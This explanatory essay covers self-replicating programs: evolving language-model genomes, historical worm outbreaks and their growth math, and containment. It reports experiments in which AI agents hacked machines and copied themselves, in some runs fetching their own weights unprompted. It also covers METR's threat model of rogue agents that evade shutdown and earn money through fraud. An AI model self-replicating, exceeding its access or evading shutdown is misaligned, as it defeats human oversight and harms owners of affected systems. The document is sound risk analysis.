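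Self-copying can start without a designed ancestor, but whether it does depends on the programming language. The shortest self-copying program that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, was 60 bytes long, and they managed 25 bytes in a modified version. No replicator arose in either version after billions of program runs, though a hand-written one often took over quickly. In one version of the Brainfuck-based language, four bytes are enough to copy. Nobody wrote the replicators that arose in the Brainfuck-based language, but people chose a language in which copying was easy.

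### Language models that train their offspring

Hintze tested whether language models could evolve in November 2026. Instead of copying weights, each model passed on a text, which Hintze calls its genome. Ordinary software called "the box" managed the cycle:

1. The box prompts a model with "Let there be life!", and the model writes out a genome.
2. The box runs the genome as a program, which writes a second program, the trainer.
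3. The trainer builds a new language model with untrained weights and trains it to write the same genome in response to the same prompt.
4. The box prompts the new model, and the cycle starts again.

The genome has the same two uses as von Neumann's blueprints. The box follows it as instructions for building the offspring, and the offspring learns it as a text to pass on. A language model chooses each character partly by chance, so it sometimes writes a wrong one, and these errors are the mutations.

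Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which was 1,791 bytes long and trained models of about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze followed it for three generations. Of the 20 texts each model wrote, 14 or 15 were exact copies, and every error in the others was fatal. One faulty copy, for instance, saved the trained model under a misspelled name, so the box could not find it.

Hintze then added comments to the end of the genome. One model wrote "evs." for "ever" in a comment, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the error. One of those offspring passed it on to all 20 of its own. This is the same test as adding `#hi` to the self-printing line of Python.

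Five of nine leading models could also write such genomes, as could two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters, but none of the smaller models that Hintze ran locally could.

### From 5.5% to 92% exact copies

To see whether selection could improve a model, Hintze began with one that copied itself exactly only about 5.5% of the time. Its genome contained 48 comment lines that served as genes, which the trainer read to set the new model's size and other training details. An error in a gene changed the training a little instead of breaking the program.

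Each of the 100 models in a generation had a computing budget of 40 units, where one unit is a trillion arithmetic operations. Each offspring took one unit, so a model whose training took C units had 40 − C offspring, rounded down. The box drew 100 texts at random from all the offspring to start the next generation.

Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose to 92%. Two mutations account for the increase, each of which disabled two genes by deleting the line break between them.

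| Model | Training cost | Offspring | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| After the first mutation, which made the model slightly larger | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| After the second, which increased how much it changed at each training step | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made training more demanding, so the model had three fewer offspring than the ancestor, but ten more exact copies among them. All 88 working models in the last generation descended from one that had both mutations. The population had nearly died out earlier, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of the first three generations after the start.

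An earlier population died out because Hintze selected the models that used the fewest resources to reproduce. One mutant used very few because it barely trained its offspring. It filled 99 of the 100 places for parents, but its offspring could not reproduce.

### A controller for falling blocks

These models had only become better at copying. Hintze next tested whether a lineage could learn a separate task. Small and large blocks fall down a screen, and a simple simulated agent has to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. The agent has a blind spot between its sensors, so it cannot tell the sizes apart from a single reading and must remember earlier ones. Its controller is a table of 64 letters in the genome. Each letter determines how the agent moves and what it remembers for one combination of sensor readings and memory.

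A model that copied its genome accurately would rarely vary the controller, so the trainer showed the new model eight versions of the genome with random changes to the controller's letters. The model learned to vary about four of those letters in each offspring while copying the rest of the genome reliably.

At each step, the box scored the controllers in 20 offspring and continued with the best-scoring offspring that could still reproduce. The first controller handled 47.5% of the test blocks correctly. After eight steps the lineage had passed 77.5%, the maximum possible without memory, and at step 107 it had a perfect controller. The run took an hour and a quarter on one GPU.

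The language model did not speed up the search. The table of letters improved at about the same rate when Hintze ran the same selection on it alone, with an ordinary program making the changes. The experiment does show that a language model can carry a useful trait, vary it and pass it on, but the selection was artificial because the box evaluated every controller.

Parts of the genome that were not under selection deteriorated. In a separate lineage, Hintze included 100 facts, such as the capital of France, but did not select for them. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors and the model answered 84 questions correctly. A mutation at step 97 even damaged the code that varied the controller, leaving that code unable to write three of its 12 letters.

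### Why accurate copying can end evolution

Selection usually favors accurate copying because most mutations do harm. Suppose two variants each leave ten offspring per generation, but copying errors break three of the ten in one variant and none in the other. The exact copier leaves 10/7 times as many working offspring per parent in each generation, so after ten generations it has about 35 times as many descendants. The error-prone variant may die out before it produces a useful mutation.

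A program can switch off its copying errors, which living things cannot do when they copy their genes. Hintze observed this in populations of models that used their weights as the genome. Each model wrote a program that copied the model's weights, changed a few of them at random and saved the result as the offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and tested the models on the falling-block task. Average scores rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes accumulated faster than selection removed them.

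Another 12 populations at that rate survived because they stopped changing. All 12 independently developed models that wrote `#0` in the line of code that altered the weights. This turned the rest of the line into a comment, so the program still copied the weights but no longer changed them. Hintze then prevented models that were identical to their parents from having offspring, but all 80 populations tested under this rule died out.

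The lineage that learned to catch blocks avoided this problem because only its controller changed. In the weight-copying models, the same random changes affected both the controller and the code that did the copying. A population that stops mutating can keep multiplying while its surroundings suit it, but it can no longer adapt if they change.

### A child of a real language model

Hintze's small models had learned little besides their own genomes. To test whether a more useful model could reproduce in this way, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, an open-weight model with 0.6 billion parameters. Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, far too much text to fit in a genome, so the genome ran a program that trained the child from its parent. The program had the parent generate a large collection of texts, then trained the child, which started with random weights, to predict each next token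 as the parent would. It also trained the child on the genome itself at regular intervals.

After about a billion tokens of training, most of the texts the child wrote as its own genome worked, and many were exact copies. But even with 2 billion tokens, it recovered much less of its parent's knowledge, scoring about a third as far above chance as its parent on seven benchmarks. For example, if guessing scores 25% on a test and the parent scores 55%, the child would score about 35%. It did best on material similar to what the parent wrote unprompted and lost more of what was rare.

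More training would help, but Hintze's data don't show whether the child would ever catch up. Making the child trained on 2 billion tokens took about three days on a high-end gaming graphics card. Hintze estimates that making 100 children, each with five times as much training, would take one such card about four and a half years, and evolution needs many generations. Hintze measured only the first generation and expects each later generation to lose more.

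Hintze also had to train the parent, Qwen3-0.6B, to reproduce a working genome, because it could not write one itself. The smallest model that wrote its own had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many, and copying a model of that size through its own texts would take far more computing.

An alternative is to copy the weights and then briefly retrain the copy on a collection of texts that it inherits and changes. This would preserve most of the parent's knowledge and require only a file copy and a short training run. Changes to the texts would provide heritable variation. Hintze did not test this method and knows of nobody who has combined all its parts, although other researchers have had models write their own training material. Selection might still favor exact copying, since a model that skipped the retraining would reproduce with less computation and avoid harmful changes.

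### Have viruses in the wild evolved?

Programmers have made nearly all the important changes to computer viruses and worms. The World's *Our Computers, Our Viruses, Our Selves* (2016) presents a common view that code never mutates and that its development is "more similar to intelligent design than to natural selection". Security researchers sometimes say that viruses evolve, but they may mean something weaker. *Metamorphism* (2026) counts a virus as evolving if it modifies its own code while copying itself. The self-rewriting viruses that Spafford discussed would meet this definition, although their behavior stays the same.

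Code does sometimes mutate, however. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) describes a variant of the CIH virus created by random damage. The damage hit code that the virus did not need, so the virus could still copy itself, but most antivirus scanners no longer recognized it. An error in Microsoft Word also produced thousands of variants of macro viruses, which spread in the small programs that documents can contain.

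*Mushy Mutating Macros* reports that simple corruption created almost all of the more than 70 variants of one macro virus, NPAD. According to the paper, the virus survived because about half of its 100 lines of code rarely run. However, Virus Bulletin's *Macro Viruses* (1999) describes damaged viruses that could no longer replicate.

A damaged virus that scanners miss can leave more copies than the original, and those copies inherit the damage. This is natural selection on a small scale, but it preserved viruses that had lost or altered code they did not need. Unlike in Avida, there is no sign that it built up a new ability over many steps. Virus Bulletin's *Flibi night* (2011) describes a virus designed so that mutations could change its behavior. But Iliopoulos and colleagues judged that self-evolving malware had yet to appear, and none of these accounts describes a worm that acquired a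 new ability by mutation.

### The eight questions for evolving programs

| Question | Tierra's programs | Replicators from random code | Hintze's small models with text genomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it run without step-by-step direction? | Yes. | Yes, whenever the system pairs it with another program. | Yes, once the box has started the cycle. |
| Does it choose its own means? | No. Each program follows its code, and new methods come from mutation and selection. | No. | No. |
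| Does it obtain what it needs to keep running? | Partly. It requests memory, and hyper-parasites take processor time from parasites. | Partly. It overwrites other programs to gain space. | No. The box supplies a fixed budget. |
| Does it set its own goals? | No. | No. | No. |
| Does it make a working copy? | Yes, though parasites need a host. | Yes. | Yes. |
| Can the copy make copies? | Yes. | Yes. | Yes. |
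| How much of the work do the surroundings do? | A good deal. The simulated computer runs the programs and causes most of the mutations. | A good deal. The system brings programs together and runs them. | Most of it. The box runs the genome, trains the offspring and prompts it. |
| Are differences between copies inherited? | Yes. | Yes. | Yes. |

The answer in the fourth row is "no" even though evolving programs can look as if they are trying to multiply. A Tierra parasite has no aim it could change or give up. Parasites became common because their code made copies, and programs that copied less well disappeared.

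If the Darwinian criterion for life does not require chemistry, all three kinds of program meet it, and Hintze accepts this for the small language models. An agent that only makes exact copies of its weights does not meet it. Ray's definition is stricter because it requires open-ended evolution, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe what happened in Tierra as "limited but interesting".

Hintze's 12 frozen populations met the Darwinian criterion until `#0` switched off their mutations. They then stopped meeting it, even though their members continued to run and reproduce as before.

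## How fast do self-copying programs spread, and what do they cost?

Worms in real outbreaks have done their damage without evolving. The size of an outbreak depended on how quickly each copy made more copies and how quickly people removed them.

### A model of an outbreak

In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) described a worm's growth with an equation that also applies to epidemics in a limited population:

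da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable hosts that already have the worm, and t is the time in hours. K is the number of hosts that each copy of the worm infects per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable host is still clean. The factor 1 − a accounts for attempts on hosts that already have the worm. Once three-quarters of the vulnerable hosts have it, each copy infects only K/4 new hosts per hour, because three out of four vulnerable hosts it reaches are already infected.

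At first 1 − a is close to 1, and the number of copies doubles every ln 2 / K hours, where ln 2 is about 0.69. If K is 2, each copy infects another host every 30 minutes on average, but the population doubles in only 21 minutes because new copies start infecting hosts before the 30 minutes are up. Growth in absolute numbers is fastest when half the hosts have the worm. After that it slows, and the whole outbreak follows an S-shaped curve:

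a = 1 / (1 + e^(−K(t − T))),

where T is the time at which half the hosts have the worm.

The equation assumes that the worm picks addresses at random, that all copies work equally fast and that nobody fixes any hosts. K rises with the number of vulnerable hosts, because a random guess is then more likely to hit one. If owners fix half of them before an outbreak, K falls by half.

Staniford and colleagues also assumed that an infected host stays infected. To drop that assumption, let r be the rate at which owners clean infected hosts, so that a host carries the worm for 1/r hours on average. The equation becomes

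da/dt = K·a·(1 − a) − r·a.

Early growth now depends on K − r, so the population shrinks whenever r is greater than K. This means a worm dies out if the average copy infects fewer than one other host before somebody removes it.

If K is again 2 and owners clean a host after one hour on average (r = 1), the worm still spreads, but its doubling time rises from 21 minutes to 42. If cleaned hosts can catch the worm again, the outbreak levels off with a fraction 1 − r/K of hosts infected, which is half in this case. The worm would disappear if owners cleaned hosts in less than half an hour on average.

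### Code Red

Code Red attacked web servers running Microsoft's software in July 2001, about two weeks after Microsoft had published a fix. The first version spread slowly because a programming mistake made every copy work through the same lists of addresses, so new copies mostly tried hosts that earlier copies had already tried. On July 19, a new version began to spread that generated different random addresses on each host. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 addresses infected in less than 14 hours.

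Researchers could count the infected computers because they monitored a block containing 1/256 of all internet addresses. A computer that tried to contact nonexistent machines there was probably choosing addresses at random, as the worm did.

Moore and colleagues compared their counts with the equation, using K = 1.6 per hour, which gives a doubling time of 26 minutes. Staniford and colleagues estimated K at 1.8 from the number of attempts per hour that reached a single organization, which gives 23 minutes. With 360,000 vulnerable hosts and K = 1.6, the equation predicts a peak of 1.6 × 360,000 / 4 = 144,000 new infections per hour, or 2,400 per minute. The measured peak was just over 2,000 per minute.

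An outbreak stays small for most of the time it takes to spread. A worm that starts on one host and doubles every 26 minutes takes about eight hours to reach 359,000 hosts, and almost six of those hours pass before it reaches 10,000.

Code Red stopped spreading at midnight Greenwich time that day because its author had programmed it to switch to attacking the White House website, not because people had stopped it. By then it had reached most of the servers it would reach. Restarting a server removed the worm, but the server could catch it again immediately, and many did while their administrators were installing the fix.

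Some infected computers had the wrong date, so their copies of the worm kept spreading past the deadline. These copies restarted the outbreak on August 1, when the date allowed the worm to spread from other servers again. Staniford and colleagues found that K had fallen to about 0.7 and inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half the vulnerable servers in the intervening 11 days. But Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses on the first day of the new outbreak, more than three-quarters of July's total. The two measures imply different amounts of repair, but enough servers remained vulnerable for the worm to return every month.

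### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, spread on January 25, 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had fixed six months earlier. The whole worm fit in one 404-byte packet, and a copy could send packets as fast as its host's connection allowed without waiting for replies. A copy of Code Red had to wait for a reply or a timeout before it could finish with an address.

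In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that each copy initially infected about seven hosts per minute, and gave the doubling time as 8.5 seconds. At that rate, spreading from one host to 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings (log₂ 75,000), or 2 minutes and 18 seconds.

Strictly, 8.5 seconds is 1/K, the average time one copy takes to infect another host. By the equation, the population doubles in ln 2 / K, or about 6 seconds, and would reach 75,000 in just over a minute and a half. The same paper's 37-minute doubling time for Code Red is also 1/K, which is why it is longer than the 26 minutes above.

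The real outbreak took about ten minutes to reach 90% of the vulnerable hosts, mainly because Slammer clogged the networks it was using. Early on, each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second. At that rate, 75,000 copies would have tried 300 million a second, but the worldwide total peaked at about 55 million a second after three minutes. Copies on the same network competed for one connection, and some networks failed altogether. Running out of new hosts explains little of the delay, since in the equation the worm takes only about 20 seconds to get from 50% to 90%.

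Within an hour, many organizations were blocking Slammer's packets. This relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable host already had the worm. The total of 75,000 infected hosts is a minimum, because Slammer's random number generator was faulty and many copies never sent packets to an address that Moore and colleagues were monitoring.

### From seconds to days

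An AI agent that carries its own model cannot spread nearly this fast. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 300 million times as large as Slammer.

Palisade Research built a public simulator to estimate how fast such agents could multiply. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator uses the copying times and success rates from the group's experiment and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In one simulated scenario, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes.

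Palisade calls this an upper limit because the experiment's targets were so easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security expert who also questioned the Toronto results, described such test environments as "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. The assumption of unlimited targets matters just as much, since at the same pace there would be 169 million copies after 24 hours, each needing at least one large GPU.

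Another weakness of the scenario is that the copies would run on Qwen, which Air and colleagues found far less successful than Claude. If each attempt takes 50 minutes and 9% succeed, as at the second step of Qwen3.5-122B's chain, one agent becomes only three or four in 12 hours. Because growth compounds, one agent would become about 60 in the same time at the 33% success rate that the smaller Qwen3.6-27B achieved at the first step.

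An AI worm on household devices would be slower still. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of "days". If it doubles every three days when nobody removes any copies, one copy becomes about 1,000 in a month. K is then 0.69 / 3, or 0.23 per day, so the worm dies out if owners clean their devices within 1 / 0.23, or about 4.3, days on average.

Owners may well take longer. Companies need a median of ten days to detect an intruder. If half the infected hosts are still running the worm after that time, it keeps growing, but its doubling time rises to 4.3 days and it makes 128 copies in a month instead of 1,000.

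The calculation also treats all hosts alike. Suppose instead that half the vulnerable hosts are office servers, which administrators clean within a day, and half are television boxes that nobody ever checks. The worm can no longer build up on the servers, but it keeps spreading among the boxes, doubling every five to six days. Code Red's monthly return likewise depended on servers that nobody maintained.

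The table compares these speeds. The third column is 1/K, the average cleaning time below which the worm would die out.

| Program | Early doubling time | Owners would have to clean hosts within | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 6 seconds | 8.5 seconds | Measured outbreak |
| Code Red | 26 minutes | 37 minutes | Measured outbreak |
| Palisade's simulated agents | 53 minutes | 76 minutes | Simulation with unlimited targets |
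| Toronto AI worm | About a day | About a day and a half | Five days to reach half of 33 machines |
| AI worm on household devices | 3 days | 4.3 days | Assumed |

No administrator could have cleaned a server within 8.5 seconds, or reliably within 37 minutes. Several days is enough time for people to act if they notice the worm.

### Damage without a destructive program

A worm's author pays almost nothing for an extra copy. The costs fall on the owners of infected hosts, who have to clean them and do without them in the meantime. They also fall on people who share a network with those hosts or depend on their owners' services.

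Slammer had no instructions to damage anything, but it led to canceled flights and interfered with elections. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), reports that it also disrupted some of Bank of America's cash machines and emergency operators' terminals in Bellevue, Washington. Most of the disruption came from infected machines sending packets so fast that they blocked their own organization's connection or crashed its network equipment. Code Red also crashed some routers and printers that it could not infect, because they could not handle its requests.

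Cost estimates for these outbreaks are much less reliable than counts of infected hosts. Moore and colleagues cite $2.6 billion for recovering from Code Red and a separate worm, CodeRedII. That comes to more than $7,000 for each address Code Red infected in July, which seems high for a worm that mostly reached home and small-business users and disappeared when they restarted their machines. CodeRedII was harder to remove and left a backdoor for other attackers, so it may account for a large part of the total.

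In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) examined the published figures for past worms and judged many of them unreliable. The report focuses on worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many computers. These tend to do more lasting harm than a worm like Slammer, because an organization can restart a clogged network but may not be able to recover its files.

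### NotPetya

The most expensive worm so far was probably NotPetya, part of a long Russian campaign of cyber and military attacks against Ukraine. In June 2017, the attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It encrypted the files on each computer and displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore them.

NotPetya's makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine. It searched for other computers mainly on the network it was already in, whereas Code Red and Slammer tried addresses all over the internet. But many foreign companies used the accounting program in their Ukrainian offices. Once the worm was on one of these companies' internal networks, it copied itself to offices in other countries. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers.

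Stuxnet and NotPetya both spread beyond their intended targets, but only NotPetya damaged data wherever it spread. Its makers had tried to limit the harm by controlling where the worm went, but they lost that control once they released it.

The worm also harmed companies it never infected. The economist Matteo Crosignani and colleagues found that the effects on the victims' customers multiplied the initial loss of profits about fourfold.

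Halstead and Righetti put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion and the damage from WannaCry, another 2017 worm, at about $1 billion. Wired magazine had already reported in 2018 that a White House assessment put NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion, a figure confirmed by Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser. The losses that Wired listed for six large companies, including $870 million at the drug maker Merck and $300 million at Maersk, add up to only about $2.3 billion, so most of the total is an estimate of losses elsewhere. Halstead and Righetti warn that the historical data are limited, so $10 billion is best read as an order of magnitude.

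They also estimate that, with modest changes to the code, the two worms could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion in the worst case. That figure is for hypothetical outbreaks, so it is less certain than the estimate for NotPetya.

### What experts expect from AI-built worms

NotPetya and WannaCry both used attack software that the US National Security Agency had developed, and both outbreaks came within about two months of its leak in April 2017. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the hardest part of making such a worm is finding a suitable flaw and writing a program to exploit it. They call the program an "elite exploit" if it works on more than ten million systems, gives an attacker extensive control and requires no action by the victim.

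Many people might use a self-copying program if they had one. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that reached thousands to tens of millions of systems. This became much harder as security improved, and states have carried out the recent major attacks, but AI could again enable individuals to release worms that spread this widely.

To estimate the effect, Halstead and Righetti, together with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) between July 2025 and January 2026. The respondents considered two situations. In the first, AI did not improve further. In the second, a study at the end of 2025 had found that the best AI models enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit when each worked alone and full-time for three months. By default,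 respondents were to assume that anyone could download the models and that they had no safeguards.

In the second situation, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high as in the first. The median estimate of total expected damage for the year was two to five times as high and reached tens of billions of dollars. Expected damage is the average of all outcomes, weighted by their probability. For example, if the chance of a $10 billion attack rose from 10% to 30%, the expected damage from such attacks would rise from $1 billion to $3 billion, even though an attack would still be unlikely.

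Halstead and Righetti also estimated the risk by multiplying the number of groups that could make such a worm, the share of those groups that would release it and the damage it would do. This gave an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The figure is lower partly because it covers only the first major attack of the year.

The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, so replacing a few of them could have changed the medians considerably. They disagreed about how willing states are to release worms and how capable criminal groups are. They had also read an earlier version of the report before answering, so their broad agreement with the report about the size of the risk is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. Halstead and Righetti describe the survey as a pilot and its numbers as order-of-magnitude guides. The results support the claim that widespread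 access to elite exploits would make costly worms considerably more likely, but they can't show whether the increase would be twofold or tenfold.

The estimates also depend on AI reaching a capability that it did not have when the survey began. The median expert expected AI to reach it in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because the forecasts came before Anthropic's Mythos model, which was far better than earlier models at turning software flaws into working attacks. They do not think AI has met the survey's condition, because Anthropic has not released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model with the same ability would.

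The survey covers worms that people build with AI's help and that cannot rewrite themselves after release, so it offers little evidence about a worm like the one from Toronto. Such a worm could spread without an elite exploit by using a different known weakness on each host, but it would spread much more slowly than NotPetya.

Real attacks in 2026 provide some evidence that AI makes attackers more productive, but no measurement of an AI worm's growth or cost. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) assesses how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of attacks in cases from December 2025 to August 2026 where people misused its Claude models. Anthropic considers AI-written exploits a danger, but considers AI's help at every stage of an attack a greater one, because it lets people with fewer resources attack more targets faster. That help could raise K in the growth equation even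 for a worm that doesn't carry a language model.

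## How are self-copying programs stopped, and who is responsible?

Cleaning one infected computer removes one copy of a worm, but the other copies can replace it. Suppose a worm has 1,000 copies and doubles every day, and administrators clean 990 of the infected computers in one afternoon without fixing the flaw that let it in. The ten remaining copies grow back to 1,000 in less than a week, because a hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings. Air and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a self-copying agent "at a single point", because defenders have to disable every copy.

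Finding every copy is rarely practical, so defenders usually look for something that all the copies depend on.

### WannaCry

The WannaCry worm began to spread on May 12, 2017, through a flaw in Windows' file-sharing service. It encrypted each computer's files and demanded $300 in bitcoin. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run the National Health Service's hospitals and other services. The British health department later estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million, mostly for computer work afterward. Worldwide, the worm did an estimated $1 billion in damage.

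Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, accidentally stopped the outbreak that afternoon. He noticed that the worm tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody owned, and he registered it for about $10 so that he could count infections. Each new copy tried the address first and quit if it got an answer, so once the address existed, new copies quit everywhere. Hutchins thinks the makers wanted the worm to stop when analysts were studying it, because test systems often answer requests for any address.

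The registered address did not restore files or fix the flaw. It also failed to protect computers whose networks blocked access to it, and attackers soon tried to revive the worm by flooding the address with traffic. Patching gives longer protection because a fixed computer can no longer become a host. Microsoft had published a fix two months before the outbreak and now released one for Windows XP, which it no longer supported. But a fix works only if owners install it. In August 2018 the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC connected a new machine that carried a variant of WannaCry, and the worm halted production in several of its factories.

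### Conficker

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread to millions of Windows computers, although Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier for the main flaw it used. Defenders can easily block a fixed web address, so each infected computer used the date to calculate a new list of 250 addresses every day and checked them for instructions. Conficker's makers needed to register only one of those addresses to send it orders.

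Researchers worked out the calculation, so they could list the addresses in advance. In February 2009 Microsoft, security companies and the organizations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the addresses before the makers could use them. The makers responded in March with a version that calculated 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than 100 countries' domains. Each infected computer tried 500 of them, picked at random, so a single address would reach 1% of the infected computers in a day, or 50,000 out of five million. The defenders had to block all 50,000 addresses every day to prevent this.

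They largely succeeded, but the new version could also pass updates directly between infected computers, and in April the makers used this route to install other malicious software. The group could not use its own addresses to clean the computers, because Conficker accepted only instructions signed with its makers' secret key. A review of the group's work listed keeping the makers from controlling the network as its biggest success and failing to clean the computers as its biggest failure.

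In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million computers were still infected with the Conficker worm six years after it appeared, long after its makers had abandoned it. National clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference.

### Which of these means would stop an AI worm?

Seizing addresses would do little to stop an AI worm that carries its own model, because the worm doesn't have to contact any address or get orders from its makers. A worm that calls a model on a company's servers is easier to stop, since the company can block the worm's accounts. An off-switch like WannaCry's has to be in the program from the start. Researchers may include one, as Shoch and Hupp did at Xerox PARC, but criminals have little reason to. A worm that can edit its own code, like the one from Toronto, might remove the switch.

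Patching would still help, but less than it did against WannaCry. Suppose each vulnerable host has one of ten equally common weaknesses. If owners fix one of these weaknesses on every affected host, each copy initially infects 10% fewer hosts per day. To stop the worm, owners would have to fix most of the weaknesses, including default passwords, or divide their networks so that a copy can reach few other machines.

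Because these agents need a model to run, defenders have some new ways to stop them. In a minority of the successful runs at Palisade, the agent downloaded the weights from the public site Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. A download site can refuse such requests, but the agent could then copy its own weights instead. A worm also needs machines with GPUs. These are much rarer than ordinary computers, so their owners could protect or disconnect them first. Training the model to refuse is a weaker defence because, as Air and colleagues note, anyone with the weights can remove the refusals with further training.

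### METR's analysis of rogue replication

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), the research group METR considered AI agents that nobody controls and that pay for their own computing, copy themselves and evade shutdown. A population of these agents could start from model weights that a company published or a thief stole, or from a model that copied itself off a company's servers. METR found no decisive barrier to the population growing large enough to do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

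METR's main example of how agents could make money was email fraud, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier and ask for a payment. It estimated that agents with 5% of this market would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Air and colleagues put the price of a GPU able to run the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, so $100 million would rent roughly 5,700 to 11,400 of them for a year.

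Earning that much would be difficult. The agents would compete with human criminals who can use the same models, and banks would adapt to the fraud. The agents would also need to buy or rent GPUs, and large orders attract attention. METR nevertheless expected the authorities to struggle to shut down such a population, because the agents could spread over many small sites under false names and use the anonymity tools that criminals already use, so finding one site would not necessarily lead to the others.

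Every copy stops when its server is shut down, so the difficulty is finding the servers faster than the agents start new copies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that cites METR, overstates this difficulty when it argues that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can reliably replicate.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also points out that no organization has the authority to order a shutdown across all the networks where copies may be running. It recommends setting limits on the number of copies and their total spending before an agent goes into use. These limits work while the agent depends on its operator's account, but not once it has its own money or has captured computers.

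METR has since studied the companies' own computers. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses whether AI models could start "rogue deployments" there, meaning copies that run without the company's permission. An agent inside a company would already be near the weights and the GPUs, so it could skip the hardest steps of copying itself elsewhere. But the company can search its own machines and switch them off, while the police can't easily do that to thousands of other people's machines.

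Defenders would probably keep the advantage over rogue agents. They have far more computing power and better models, because the best models stay on companies' servers. If the agents run on an open-weight model, defenders can download the same model and study its behavior. The agents also have to hide while they earn money, and customers, payments and large file transfers all leave traces.

Air and colleagues are less optimistic. They expect that models able to copy themselves will run on ever cheaper hardware, and they warn of a scattered population that "no one owns". Conficker suggests that both views could be right, since defenders took control of the network from its makers but a million computers stayed infected. An AI worm left over in this way could keep devising attacks without anyone directing it, although its model would fall further behind the defenders' models each year.

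### What the court decided about Morris

In 1990 a jury convicted Robert Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The law at the time punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes a loss of $1,000 or more. Dealing with the worm had cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

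Morris had tried to keep the worm from slowing computers down, and he argued on appeal that the government had to prove he meant to cause a loss as well as to gain access. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The 1984 law had required knowledge for both the access and the damage, but when Congress rewrote it in 1986, it applied the word "intentionally" only to the access. The court took this change as a sign that intent to gain access was enough, so Morris's mistake about how fast his worm would multiply was no defence.

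Morris also argued that he had at most gone beyond the access he was allowed, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, all on the same network. The court answered that he had exploited flaws in the mail program and a user-lookup program to get into other computers, rather than using the programs for their normal purpose, and that his worm guessed passwords on computers where he had no account.

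Congress has since reworded the law. According to Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, one offence is now knowingly transmitting a program and intentionally causing damage with it. Other parts of the law still cover anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorization and causes damage unintentionally. Orin Kerr, a specialist in computer crime law, cites a 1996 case, *United States v. Sablan*, in which another appeals court rejected the defence Morris had tried.

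### When an agent breaks in by itself

Suppose someone tells an AI agent to break into computers and install copies of itself, and the copies reach ten times as many computers as that person expected. The reasoning in Morris's case applies directly, because the person intended the unauthorized access and need not also have intended the damage. It should not matter that the agent picked the targets and devised the attacks, since Morris did not choose his worm's hosts individually.

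The result is different if the person gave the agent an innocent task. Say the owner of an online shop asks an agent to keep the website running, and the agent breaks into another company's server and starts a copy of itself there. The owner did not intend any break-in. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* notes that even the parts of the law aimed at careless damage require intentional access, and concludes that "There's no such thing as negligently hacking someone." In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) also argues that the weak point of hacking law is its assumption that a human intended the break-in.

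Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarizes a federal appeals court ruling as meaning that an AI agent cannot violate the hacking law, but the person behind it might.

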